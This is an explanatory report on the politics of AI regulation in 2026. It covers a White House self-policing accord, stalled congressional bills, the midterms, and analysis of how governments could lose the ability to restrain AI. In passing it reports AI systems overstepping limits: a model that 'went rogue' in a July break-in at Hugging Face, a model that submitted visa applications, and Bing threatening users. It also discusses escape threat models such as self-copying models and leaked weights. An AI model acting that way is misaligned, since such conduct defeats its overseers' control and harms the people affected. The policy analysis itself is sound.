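The main political result of the September calls was an accord signed at the White House on 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's company xAI. The main promises were strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

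The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei had asked for a limit on the pace of development, but the accord contained none.

Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that its first official meeting on 15 October began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The members commissioned a report on AI risk and planned a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches, but did not discuss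 new laws or rules.

The promises became more concrete in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies choose and pay them.

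Some AI security experts had expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", according to Kahn and Forlini. Like the July 2026 incident, the Three Mile Island accident led mainly to industry self-policing. But the nuclear industry had its own inspectors, backed by a federal regulator that could close a plant, whereas the AI accord has neither.

### Where did the bills stand in December?

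VandeHei and Allen found on 2 December that eleven weeks of appeals had produced no new law. A few days later, Congress had still passed none of the main proposals.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Let Homeland Security order a shutdown | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Require independent audits | Trahan has outlined a revised version, without Obernolte as formal co-sponsor |
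| Stop Rogue AI Act | Create largely voluntary standards for AI agents | Not law |
| Mark Warner's Senate bill | Create a safety board with enforceable standards | Blocked on the Senate floor on 29 September |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model | Newly introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on the pace of development | Discussion draft |

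Hearings did not focus on the incident either. In early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive at length about whether the company's chips had reached China.

### Why was there no law?

Leaders in Washington did not want a law regulating AI. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that Trump remained opposed to regulation. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, preferred a "partnership" with AI companies. Congressional leaders decide which bills come to a vote, so even a bill with majority support can fail without one.

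Speaking outside the White House on 29 September, Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no legislation. The same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill, which would give a new safety board access to models 45 days before release. He sought unanimous consent, under which a bill passes without a vote unless a senator objects. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected because the bill gave the board too much authority. Since a single objection was enough to stop the bill, the episode is little evidence of how many senators would have supported it.

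The November election shortened the time Congress had to act. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a joint bill the following week. Six days later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) judged that the chance to act before the election had essentially gone. By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Amodei's first essay arrived just as members were about to leave Washington to campaign. The election explains less of the inaction since then, because Congress returned in November for the "lame duck" session before new members take their seats. Lieu wanted to pass his bill in that session.

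The two parties also disagreed about state laws. Cruz insisted that federal standards must deal with the "patchwork" of state rules, and the original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Lieu would accept federal standards only as a minimum that states could exceed. Republicans wanted to trade a federal safety law for ending stricter state laws, and many Democrats thought that was too much to give up. A weak federal law on those terms could have left some developers with fewer obligations than before.

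Opponents of regulation also cited competition with China. Cruz described AI as an economic and ideological race, and American officials urged other G20 governments to regulate lightly. Opponents could also point to the incident itself, because Hugging Face had to analyse the attack with a Chinese open-weight model after leading American models refused requests that looked like hacking. The company's chief executive concluded that defenders need open models without such restrictions. Some policy experts concluded that the United States should support better open models of its own, although Robert Trager of Oxford University expected governments to restrict such models instead.

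Suspicion of the large developers was also an obstacle to passing a law. Before the incident, David Sacks had accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that its smaller rivals could not meet. On 30 November he repeated this charge of regulatory capture against Amodei's plan, and said its fixed costs would be unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses now build.

Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on small firms, and companies in other industries have asked for rules that suit them. But the objection applies to some proposals much more than others. A start-up that spends less than $100 million on training would have no obligations under the Kill Switch Act. Such exemptions are risky, since a cheap model that anyone can download and modify may also be dangerous. Large companies can also capture a law by weakening it. Gold and Wu report that OpenAI was the most supportive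 of the Senate Commerce Committee's talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself.

Finally, the incident killed nobody. Senator Brian Schatz said the Senate should return to Washington if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the election, but that the matter could otherwise wait until afterwards. Schatz co-sponsored Warner's bill, so even a strong supporter of regulation did not think the July incident justified an emergency session. Deaths might have changed this, but they would not have guaranteed a law, as the Sandy Hook shooting showed. Sputnik changed a great deal without killing anyone, partly because the president and the leaders of Congress wanted to respond.

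The leaders' opposition was probably the most important obstacle, and the arguments about China, state laws and regulatory capture mostly served as reasons for it. A president who wanted a law could have offered his party a compromise on each issue.

### Would the same things have happened anyway?

The incident's effect is hard to isolate because much of the response was already under way. Claude Mythos had alarmed security officials in April, and the June order and the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 had shown that the administration would intervene. Moran had introduced a bill on AI incident reporting on 25 June. Obernolte and Trahan had published an earlier draft of their legislation that month, and Warner had proposed testing by the National Security Agency before OpenAI disclosed the incident. The Kill Switch Act is also probably too detailed to have been written from scratch in two days.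 Kingdon's theory would predict this, since in his account a crisis mostly helps proposals that already exist.

The White House's preference for self-policing also predated the disclosure. Bloomberg had reported the week before that officials were considering a self-regulatory body for AI like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Earlier plans may therefore explain the accord's form, and Amodei's essay may explain its timing.

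Later events make the incident's political effect even harder to isolate. Senator Andy Kim cited several incidents that companies had disclosed in the weeks before 29 September in support of Warner's bill. The task force's first action concerned Anthropic, not OpenAI. A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications (Gold 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By early December, officials were also worried about weaknesses that AI had found in encryption.

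Some traces of the July incident remain. Lieu presented the Kill Switch Act as an answer to a model that had "gone rogue". The companies' December commitments include controls to ensure that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That wording fits what happened at Hugging Face, though it also fits the visa applications.

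Perhaps the best guess came from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, who told Kahn and Forlini the day after the disclosure that the incident might not lead to regulation by itself, but that American regulators had now had several "wake-up moments" within a few months. In the threshold model described earlier, a change that follows several shocks can't be clearly attributed to any one of them, because each matters only in combination with the rest. The incident probably had a large effect on political attention and proposals in late July, and a much smaller one on the accord.

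### Is the pressure still building?

Someone who expects warning shots to change policy can argue that four and a half months is too short a time to judge this one. Congress took longer than that to create NASA after Sputnik, and much longer to reform banking after the 2008 financial crisis. The lack of an AI law by December is therefore only weak evidence that the incident failed as a warning shot.

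The proposals have also become stronger since July, when the main ones were a shutdown power and an audit requirement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would turn the administration's informal control over releases into a formal licence. The draft SAFE AI Act would let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Members of Congress would have had little reason to write more ambitious bills if they were simply losing interest, as Downs's cycle predicts.

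However, legislators can easily propose ambitious bills when the bills have little chance of passing. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican supporter, Celeste Maloy, and most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after it passed. At METR's rate of growth, AI could complete tasks about 18 times as long by the end of those 18 months. The White House accord could also reduce the pressure for legislation. Companies that have hired auditors and set up board committees can tell Congress that the problem is under control, and opponents of a law can ask for time to see whether the new system works.

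New incidents have kept AI in the news, so nobody can yet tell whether people are still alarmed about July or are reacting to later events. A few months without incidents would help to show which. The change of control in Congress in January will also test the explanations for the delay. Democrats won both houses in the November election, and Lieu will be in their House leadership. Johnson will no longer decide what the House votes on, and the election will no longer be an excuse for inaction. But Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto requires two-thirds of each house.

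## Can political change come without a disaster?

The European Union and California passed their AI laws without a disaster to prompt them, but neither law would stop a company from building superintelligence. Whether governments would accept much stronger limits without a disaster depends on how leaders come to believe in a danger, and on whether slower pressures such as job losses can lead them to act.

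### The case against waiting for a warning shot

Many people who worry about AI assume that governments will act only after an AI has killed people, and some hope for a limited accident. Others reply that waiting or hoping for an accident is grim, and also unsafe because the first serious one could kill everyone.

They also think political change doesn't require an accident. Concern about AI has grown for more than fifteen years, and much faster in 2026. Most people who aren't worried haven't paid attention to the arguments, and an open letter or a fairly harmless incident can change that. Large job losses could turn voters against AI even if no system ever escaped control.

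Their most original point is that other disasters are a poor comparison for superintelligence. Politicians could wait for an oil spill or a banking crisis before acting because neither threatened their own lives. Superintelligence would threaten them, so leaders who understood it should treat it like a possible war, which governments prepare for before the first attack. Governments understood the power of nuclear weapons, for example, before anyone had exploded one.

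The nuclear example supports only half of this argument. British and American officials took the atomic bomb seriously because of physicists' calculations, but they responded by building it. The American and Soviet disarmament proposals came in 1946, after Hiroshima. Leaders may accept from argument alone that a technology is powerful, but still need a demonstration before they will give it up. Covid-19 is another reason for doubt, since it threatened elderly politicians personally and most Western governments still wasted the month of warning they had.

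The response to ozone depletion is a better precedent. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most spray-can uses in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. But manufacturers had cheap substitutes, and countries signed the treaty limiting production only in 1987, after scientists had discovered the hole.

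Sceptics answer that most people form beliefs through emotion, and that they learn most from visceral events, less from history, and least from abstract predictions. A minister could agree that superintelligence is dangerous and still feel no urgency about it.

Even if political change depends on experiencing the danger, the experience might not have to be real. A detailed scenario, a film or a game could make the danger vivid without hurting anyone. In October 1983 President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles, though the change of leadership in Moscow probably mattered far more than the film. Reagan also knew that nuclear missiles existed, whereas a politician can dismiss a film about superintelligence as science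 fiction.

### Dockworkers and a backlash without a party

Losing a job is a vivid experience, and it can happen to millions of people without any single disaster. In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, Leicht argues that this makes political support for AI much more fragile than the industry assumes. He gives three reasons.

Workers who are already organised can block a technology that would benefit almost everyone else. Automating American ports looked possible for about two months, until the dockworkers' union defeated it. The union won even though rival countries had already automated their ports and the gains were clear. In December 2024 Trump, then president-elect, publicly sided with the union.

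Leicht expects AI to create many more such groups, because it does best at coding and routine analysis. However, a few tens of thousands of dockworkers could stop much of the country's trade by walking out, and most programmers and analysts lack that power. Few office workers belong to a union, and a strike is a weak threat against an employer who already wants to replace the strikers.

Leicht also thinks people will resist AI because they fear change, even if their incomes are safe. Trust in governments and technology companies is low, so nobody is well placed to reassure the public. This fear could become tied to almost any cause or scapegoat, and a party would have to take it up. Leicht suggested the Democrats, who were looking for a new message, disliked the technology industry's alliance with Republicans and had long defended workers against such changes.

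### How politicians talk about AI and work

By early 2026 few parties had taken up this fear. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, from January 2023 to April 2026. They searched for AI terms in many languages, then used an AI model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to pick out the 5,317 speeches about work from the 19,411 results. Without access to the speaker's party, the model also recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity, and what the speaker wanted done. The model's relevance labels matched a person's on 97.8% of the 538 speeches that both had coded.

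Only 2.3% of the responses that speakers proposed were about compensation, such as unemployment benefits or a shorter working week, although political scientists who study automation usually expect politicians to argue about compensating the losers. Of the other responses, promoting and investing in AI made up 55.2% of the total, regulating or restricting it 21.8%, and training 20.6%.

Parties differed mostly over whether AI was a threat. Radical-left parties described it as one in about 90% of their speeches that took a view. Conservative and liberal parties described it as an opportunity in more than 80% of theirs, and so did radical-right parties, although workers exposed to automation are more likely than others to vote for the radical right. Social democrats were split, and governing parties were more positive than opposition parties.

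The share of AI speeches that concerned work rose from 18.0% in 2023 to 33.8% in 2026, but such speeches made up only about 0.6% of everything said in parliament. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that AI has not yet created a large, settled group of losers for parties to represent. Because their study describes politics before large job losses, it is weak evidence of how politicians would react to them, but it is good evidence that anticipating such losses had not made most politicians want to restrain AI.

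### Has AI reduced white-collar employment?

The clearest signs of lost jobs concern young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied the payroll records of millions of Americans. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. There was no such fall among older workers in the exposed occupations. In October 2025, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and Brookings found no discernible disruption in the American labour market as a whole. Both findings can be true because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce.

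AI explains only some of the weakness in hiring. In 2022, interest rates rose sharply and a tax change made software developers more expensive to employ. Technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm, which helps separate the effect of AI from these other causes. But a firm that cuts costs often stops hiring beginners first, with or without AI. By mid-2025, AI had probably reduced entry-level hiring somewhat and had little effect on total employment. Both studies predate the much stronger models of 2026.

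How jobs disappear also affects the politics. A graduate who is never hired has no employer to strike against and may not know that AI was the reason. Such losses could continue for years before producing anything like the dockworkers' resistance.

### The Swing riots and the Reform Act

In 1830, English farm labourers rioted over machines that were taking away work they depended on. They earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, or beating grain out of its husks by hand. Threshing machines, invented in 1786, raised output per worker at least fivefold. They spread slowly at first and faster after 1810. The riots began in Kent in August 1830, and more than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine-breaking and other unrest followed across 45 counties. People called them the Swing riots after "Captain Swing", the made-up name rioters used to sign threatening letters.

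Bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed to the riots. To isolate the effect of threshing machines, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched farming surveys and 118,758 newspaper issues for mentions of them, then compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1% of those with one.

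This comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil to isolate the machines' effect:

1. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers grew less often on heavy clay.
2. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with none of it.
3. Heavy-soil parishes also had fewer riots from 1830 to 1832, but no less unrest before 1830.
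4. If soil affected the riots only through the machines, each additional machine caused roughly 6.5 more riots.

The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The average parish had only 0.3 riots, and the simpler comparison gives about 0.4 additional riots per machine. Part of the gap exists because the records miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised a machine in only 36 of those parishes, so each recorded machine probably represents several.

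Machines caused less unrest where labourers could find other work. The link between machines and riots was a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns as in the other half.

The riots also affected national politics. The Whig government that took office in November 1830 wanted to give parliamentary seats to the growing industrial cities and votes to more men with property. Its bill passed a crucial vote in March 1831 by 302 to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, then called an election that became almost a referendum on reform. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the 1831 election results with those of 1830, before most of the riots.

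Each additional riot nearby raised the share of seats won by reformers by 0.47 percentage points. The reformers' share rose from 42.9% to 56.6% between the two elections, and by this estimate the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1%. Aidt and Franck call this about half of the increase, though their figures give 38%. The estimated effects were much larger when they matched similar constituencies with and without riots, or used the travelling time from the Kent village where the riots began. The riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which makes it more plausible that they caused the later change. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect, so voters seem to have reacted to violence they had seen for themselves. This supports the view that beliefs follow experience.

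Members of Parliament reacted differently. Aidt and Franck later studied the 302–301 vote in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* and found that rural riots had not swayed them. Urban violence had some influence, but petitions and peaceful campaigning mattered more. The two studies are compatible, since this one concerns the politicians elected in 1830 and the earlier one concerns the people who voted in the 1831 election.

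The labourers gained very little. The government sent soldiers, a special commission passed 252 death sentences, and the Reform Act of 1832 did not give farm labourers the vote. Their anger helped pass a bill that the Whigs had wanted for years and that was unrelated to threshing. Public anger about AI and jobs could likewise help whoever already has a bill ready, including people who worry mainly about superintelligence.

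Resistance may also have slowed the technology. Caprettini and Voth (2017), in the working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that areas with riots adopted fewer new machines and registered fewer patents for decades afterwards. This finding deserves less weight because the abstract of the published article does not repeat it.

Modern office workers can vote, so they have less reason to riot than the farm labourers who took part in the Swing riots of 1830. They might also have fewer other jobs to move to. Labourers near Manchester could find factory work, but an AI able to do most office work would close many occupations at about the same time. Threshing machines had been spreading for over forty years before the riots, which began only after a bad harvest and revolutions abroad, so economic pressure alone may be slow to restrain AI.

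### Did AI matter in the 2026 midterms?

The American elections of 3 November 2026 were the first large test of AI as a political issue. The Democrats won both houses of Congress, and polls differed widely on how much AI affected the result. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects the October polls below. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) and *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) report the other two.

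| Poll | What it asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | The most important issue for your vote | AI or data centres: under 0.5%; the economy: 22% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | The most important problem facing the country | AI: 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote | AI: 1%, the lowest of all the options |
| NBC exit poll | How much AI and data centres affected your vote | Crucial or major factor: 56% |

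Most of the gap comes from differences between the questions. A voter can name only one most important issue but can call ten issues major. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity bills or noise. AI was probably the main issue for very few voters and a secondary one for many. Even the low figures are striking for a subject that affected almost nobody's vote in 2024. In the Siena poll of battleground states, AI ranked above crime and gun policy.

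Candidates behaved as if AI mattered. Hashim and colleagues report that technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising, and that the party's House campaign committee raised AI or data centres in almost half of the key battleground races. In one Montana advertisement, Paul Christiano, who proposed the definition of slow takeoff used earlier, warned that AI might cause human extinction.

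Both sides spent heavily through super PACs, groups that can raise unlimited money for elections but are not allowed to coordinate with candidates. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) recounts that the industry's main group, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's Greg Brockman. By October it was reporting no new donations. Gage counts $27.9 million spent by the industry's side up to 6 November, and $44.4 million by groups that wanted AI safety rules or campaigned against the AI companies more broadly.

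The AI industry's election spending achieved little. Its groups' biggest bet of the general election lost in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) combines these groups with the much richer cryptocurrency ones. In the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, the two industries' groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. White later added, in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), that their many victories came in races their candidates were always going to win.

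Two anti-industry groups opposed eleven candidates, and all eleven lost. Many of them might have lost anyway, since the Democrats had one of their best results in decades.

Analysts disagree about how much AI affected the 2026 midterms. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) relies on exit polls such as NBC's. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* both partly attribute the Democrats' success to public anxiety. Hashim, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), thinks AI decided few votes outside local contests. Before the election, Hashim and colleagues argued that even a small number of single-issue voters can swing a result, as they can over guns and abortion. They cited Brad Carson, who leads a network of pro-safety groups and says politics is about bringing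 together voters with intense views, even if they are few. Carson has an interest in saying so, but the comparison with guns and abortion is reasonable.

Local ballot measures provide the clearest evidence because they concerned only data centres. Opponents won 40 out of 41. These results overstate national opposition somewhat, since campaigners tend to force a vote where they expect to win. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that large majorities of voters opposed having a data centre in their own community.

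### Would public anger reduce catastrophic risk?

Voters who are angry about AI mostly want things that have little to do with superintelligence. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, told a *Newsweek* event that voters felt the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about any one thing AI had done. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the new majority to need policies that people notice in their daily lives before the 2028 election. Hardly anyone would notice a government evaluator inside a laboratory, but people would notice lower electricity bills or protections for children against chatbots, an issue over which eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October.

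The parliamentary speeches show a similar pattern. When politicians discussing AI and work called for regulation, their most common subject was copyright and protection for creative industries and the media, at 36.1%. Safeguards against job losses came next, at 27.2%. The smallest category, at 13.0%, combined human oversight with the treatment of workers managed by algorithms.

Limits on data centres are an exception, because training powerful models requires a lot of computing power. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American capacity. Such bans might slow the most dangerous projects by accident, but they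 don't make the next model safer. Developers could also build in other states or abroad, or give research priority over ordinary customers when computing power is scarce.

Public anger can still help indirectly, as the labourers' anger helped the Whigs. People who voted over their electricity bills elected politicians who will also vote on safety rules. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law early in 2027 with mandatory testing, and approval before release for the most powerful models. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California had unveiled plans for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories within three weeks of the election. These proposals bear on catastrophic risk and came without a disaster, although the July break-in and later warnings from developers probably helped.

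Many voters already believe the danger is real. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a September poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". But they rank that risk far below the economy, so a policy that addressed both worries might win more support than one aimed only at extinction. One possibility is a ban on AI that can take over a whole job. This would protect jobs, and it would also cover the systems most likely to escape control, which are those that work independently across many tasks. The ban would be difficult to enforce, because a company could sell the same system as an assistant.

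Whether political change can come without a disaster depends heavily on who loses work first. If AI replaces office workers years before manual workers, the early losses will fall more heavily on Democratic voters, while some Republican voters gain jobs building data centres. AI safety could then become a Democratic cause that Republicans oppose. If both groups lost work within about a year of each other, both parties would face angry voters. The parties' voters had not yet divided over the danger in September 2026, when 17% of both Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's 2024 voters called AI "almost certain" to destroy humanity.

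## Is it better to push for policy now or prepare for a crisis?

People who want to influence AI policy have limited time, money and political goodwill. They can use these to push for a law this year or to prepare for a crisis, when a much stronger law might pass. Waiting would let them learn more about AI before regulating it, but by then governments may no longer be able to.

### The Collingridge dilemma

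This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, governments can steer it fairly easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

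Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* says he advised governments to keep several options open and to prefer decisions they could correct quickly and cheaply. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle. Data centres used to train frontier AI have most of these features. Collingridge also thought competition made correction harder, because rivals concentrate on improving the established design and stop looking for alternatives.

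History suggests that the dilemma is real but often manageable. Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016) reviewed about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found many successes. New products often did harm through pollutants that scientists already understood. Nuclear plants and airliners were harder to analyse, but they had few operators, and engineers could build in several layers of protection. In the 1970s, biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments until they had assessed the dangers, then resumed under stricter laboratory rules.

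Parson expected more trouble with broad, loosely defined technologies, such as AI, whose effects depend on how people use them. Regulating what people do with a model they have downloaded is somewhat like gun control. But regulating the training of frontier models is a little like regulating nuclear plants, one of the easier cases, because a few companies do that training in a few very large data centres.

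Parson also points out that regulation usually arrives late and then catches up. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before governments made manufacturers clean them up. Catching up works only if the damage done in the meantime is reversible, and some people doubt that it would be with AI.

### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments that decided to restrain AI in the future would still be able to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. He judges each development by whether it would undermine a particular international agreement:

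1. Governments ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power.
2. They move all large collections of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory.
3. They restrict research that would make the limit ineffective, such as research into training the same model with less computing power.
4. They inspect each other to check that nobody is cheating.

People could keep using existing models as long as they were not catastrophically dangerous. The agreement focuses on training because it is much easier to detect than use. A frontier model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run.

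Barnett describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to enforce such an agreement. They fall into four groups, and he rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing track of hardware | Developers learn to evade chip monitoring | Existing chips spread too widely; chip production spreads to more factories | None |
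| Training limits stop working | None | Developers train across many small sites; restrictions on research fail | Algorithms improve; new methods need far less training |
| Dangerous models exist | None | None | Somebody trains one; its weights get out; a model that can survive and copy itself gets out |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody will punish violations | Society comes to depend on AI; relations between states worsen | None |

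None of the political pathways is in the last column. A government that refuses inspectors can later accept them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with intrusive nuclear inspections under the START treaties. But nobody can make researchers forget a better training method, or prove that every copy of a model is gone. The weights of a leading open model take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines.

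Better algorithms could undermine the limit quickly. By different estimates, the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that at first needed 100,000 chips would need only 1,000 after a little over four years at the lower rate, or less than 14 months at the higher one. Governments could respond by lowering the limit, but they would then have to find and inspect many more sites.

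Some pathways make others more likely. If chips spread to hidden sites, inspections have to become more intrusive, which makes states more likely to refuse them. A government that expects a ban may also stockpile chips before it takes effect, which could make matters worse.

Barnett's ratings are judgements, and he does not estimate how likely each pathway is. "Reversible" also doesn't mean easy to reverse in time. The political obstacles are what stopped American legislation in 2026, when the supply of advanced chips was still concentrated enough to track.

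### Would anyone notice a point of no return?

A point of no return is the moment after which governments can no longer restrain AI development even if they want to. Barnett argues that they might pass one without noticing. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and before a model is trained, nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do. He therefore advises governments to act early instead of waiting for a clear signal.

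On its own, this argument justifies too much. If the threshold is invisible, the same advice would have applied in any earlier year, and nobody can rule out that the threshold has already passed. The advice is more persuasive for measures that take little money or effort, which are worth taking even if the danger is distant. Governments can also track the direction of change without knowing the threshold. For example, they could measure how many chips are outside large data centres, or how small a cluster can train a model of a given ability.

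The automation of AI research is probably the most urgent of these trends. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic figures in which the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that years of progress happen within months.

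In one calculation by Chan and colleagues, the pace of progress increases tenfold within about 18 months of full automation. This assumes that no other bottleneck appears, and they consider the evidence mixed on whether computing power would be one. If progress did accelerate this much, a legislature that started drafting a law only after noticing the acceleration would probably be too late. They therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives. Their group includes senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as outside critics of the industry, so this view is not confined to people who want to stop AI.

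### What remains without limits on computing power?

Many people who favour regulation reject the kind of agreement Barnett has in mind. They may think it would give governments too much power, or that China would never comply. Barnett acknowledges that monitoring every large training run is less useful for a system based on legal liability or company reports.

The first two groups in the table matter much less to people who reject limits on computing power. A court can make a company pay for harm whether it trained its model on 100,000 chips or 100. But the other two groups still give these people reason to worry about a closing window, mainly because of irreversible releases and the industry's growing political strength. A court can bankrupt a developer without being able to recall the weights it released. Voters who depend on AI and companies with large lobbying budgets can weaken a liability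 law just as they can weaken a ban.

Someone who expects AI to develop like electricity has less reason to worry. On that view, governments will have decades to correct their mistakes, and losing the ability to halt AI completely would matter little because they would never need it.

### Does a lack of evidence justify waiting?

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. He said AI rules should rest on empirical evidence. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues made a more careful version of this argument the same year, writing that policies that commit a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence.

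Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies decide what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers learn more about harms that are easy to measure than about gradual or unprecedented ones. For example, the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth, and that record encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. Technology companies also conduct or fund much of the research.

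Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which spent decades emphasising uncertainty. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who called demands for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison shows that companies can misuse calls for more evidence, but not that such calls are wrong in the case of AI. By the mid-1960s, scientists had strong evidence that smoking killed people, whereas the evidence that AI could cause extinction still consists largely of theory and laboratory tests.

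A more useful part of Casper and colleagues' case is their distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning the sale of a certain kind of model is substantive regulation, while requiring developers to register the model and report accidents is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban. But it is also a reason to require registration and accident reports sooner, because these requirements produce the missing evidence.

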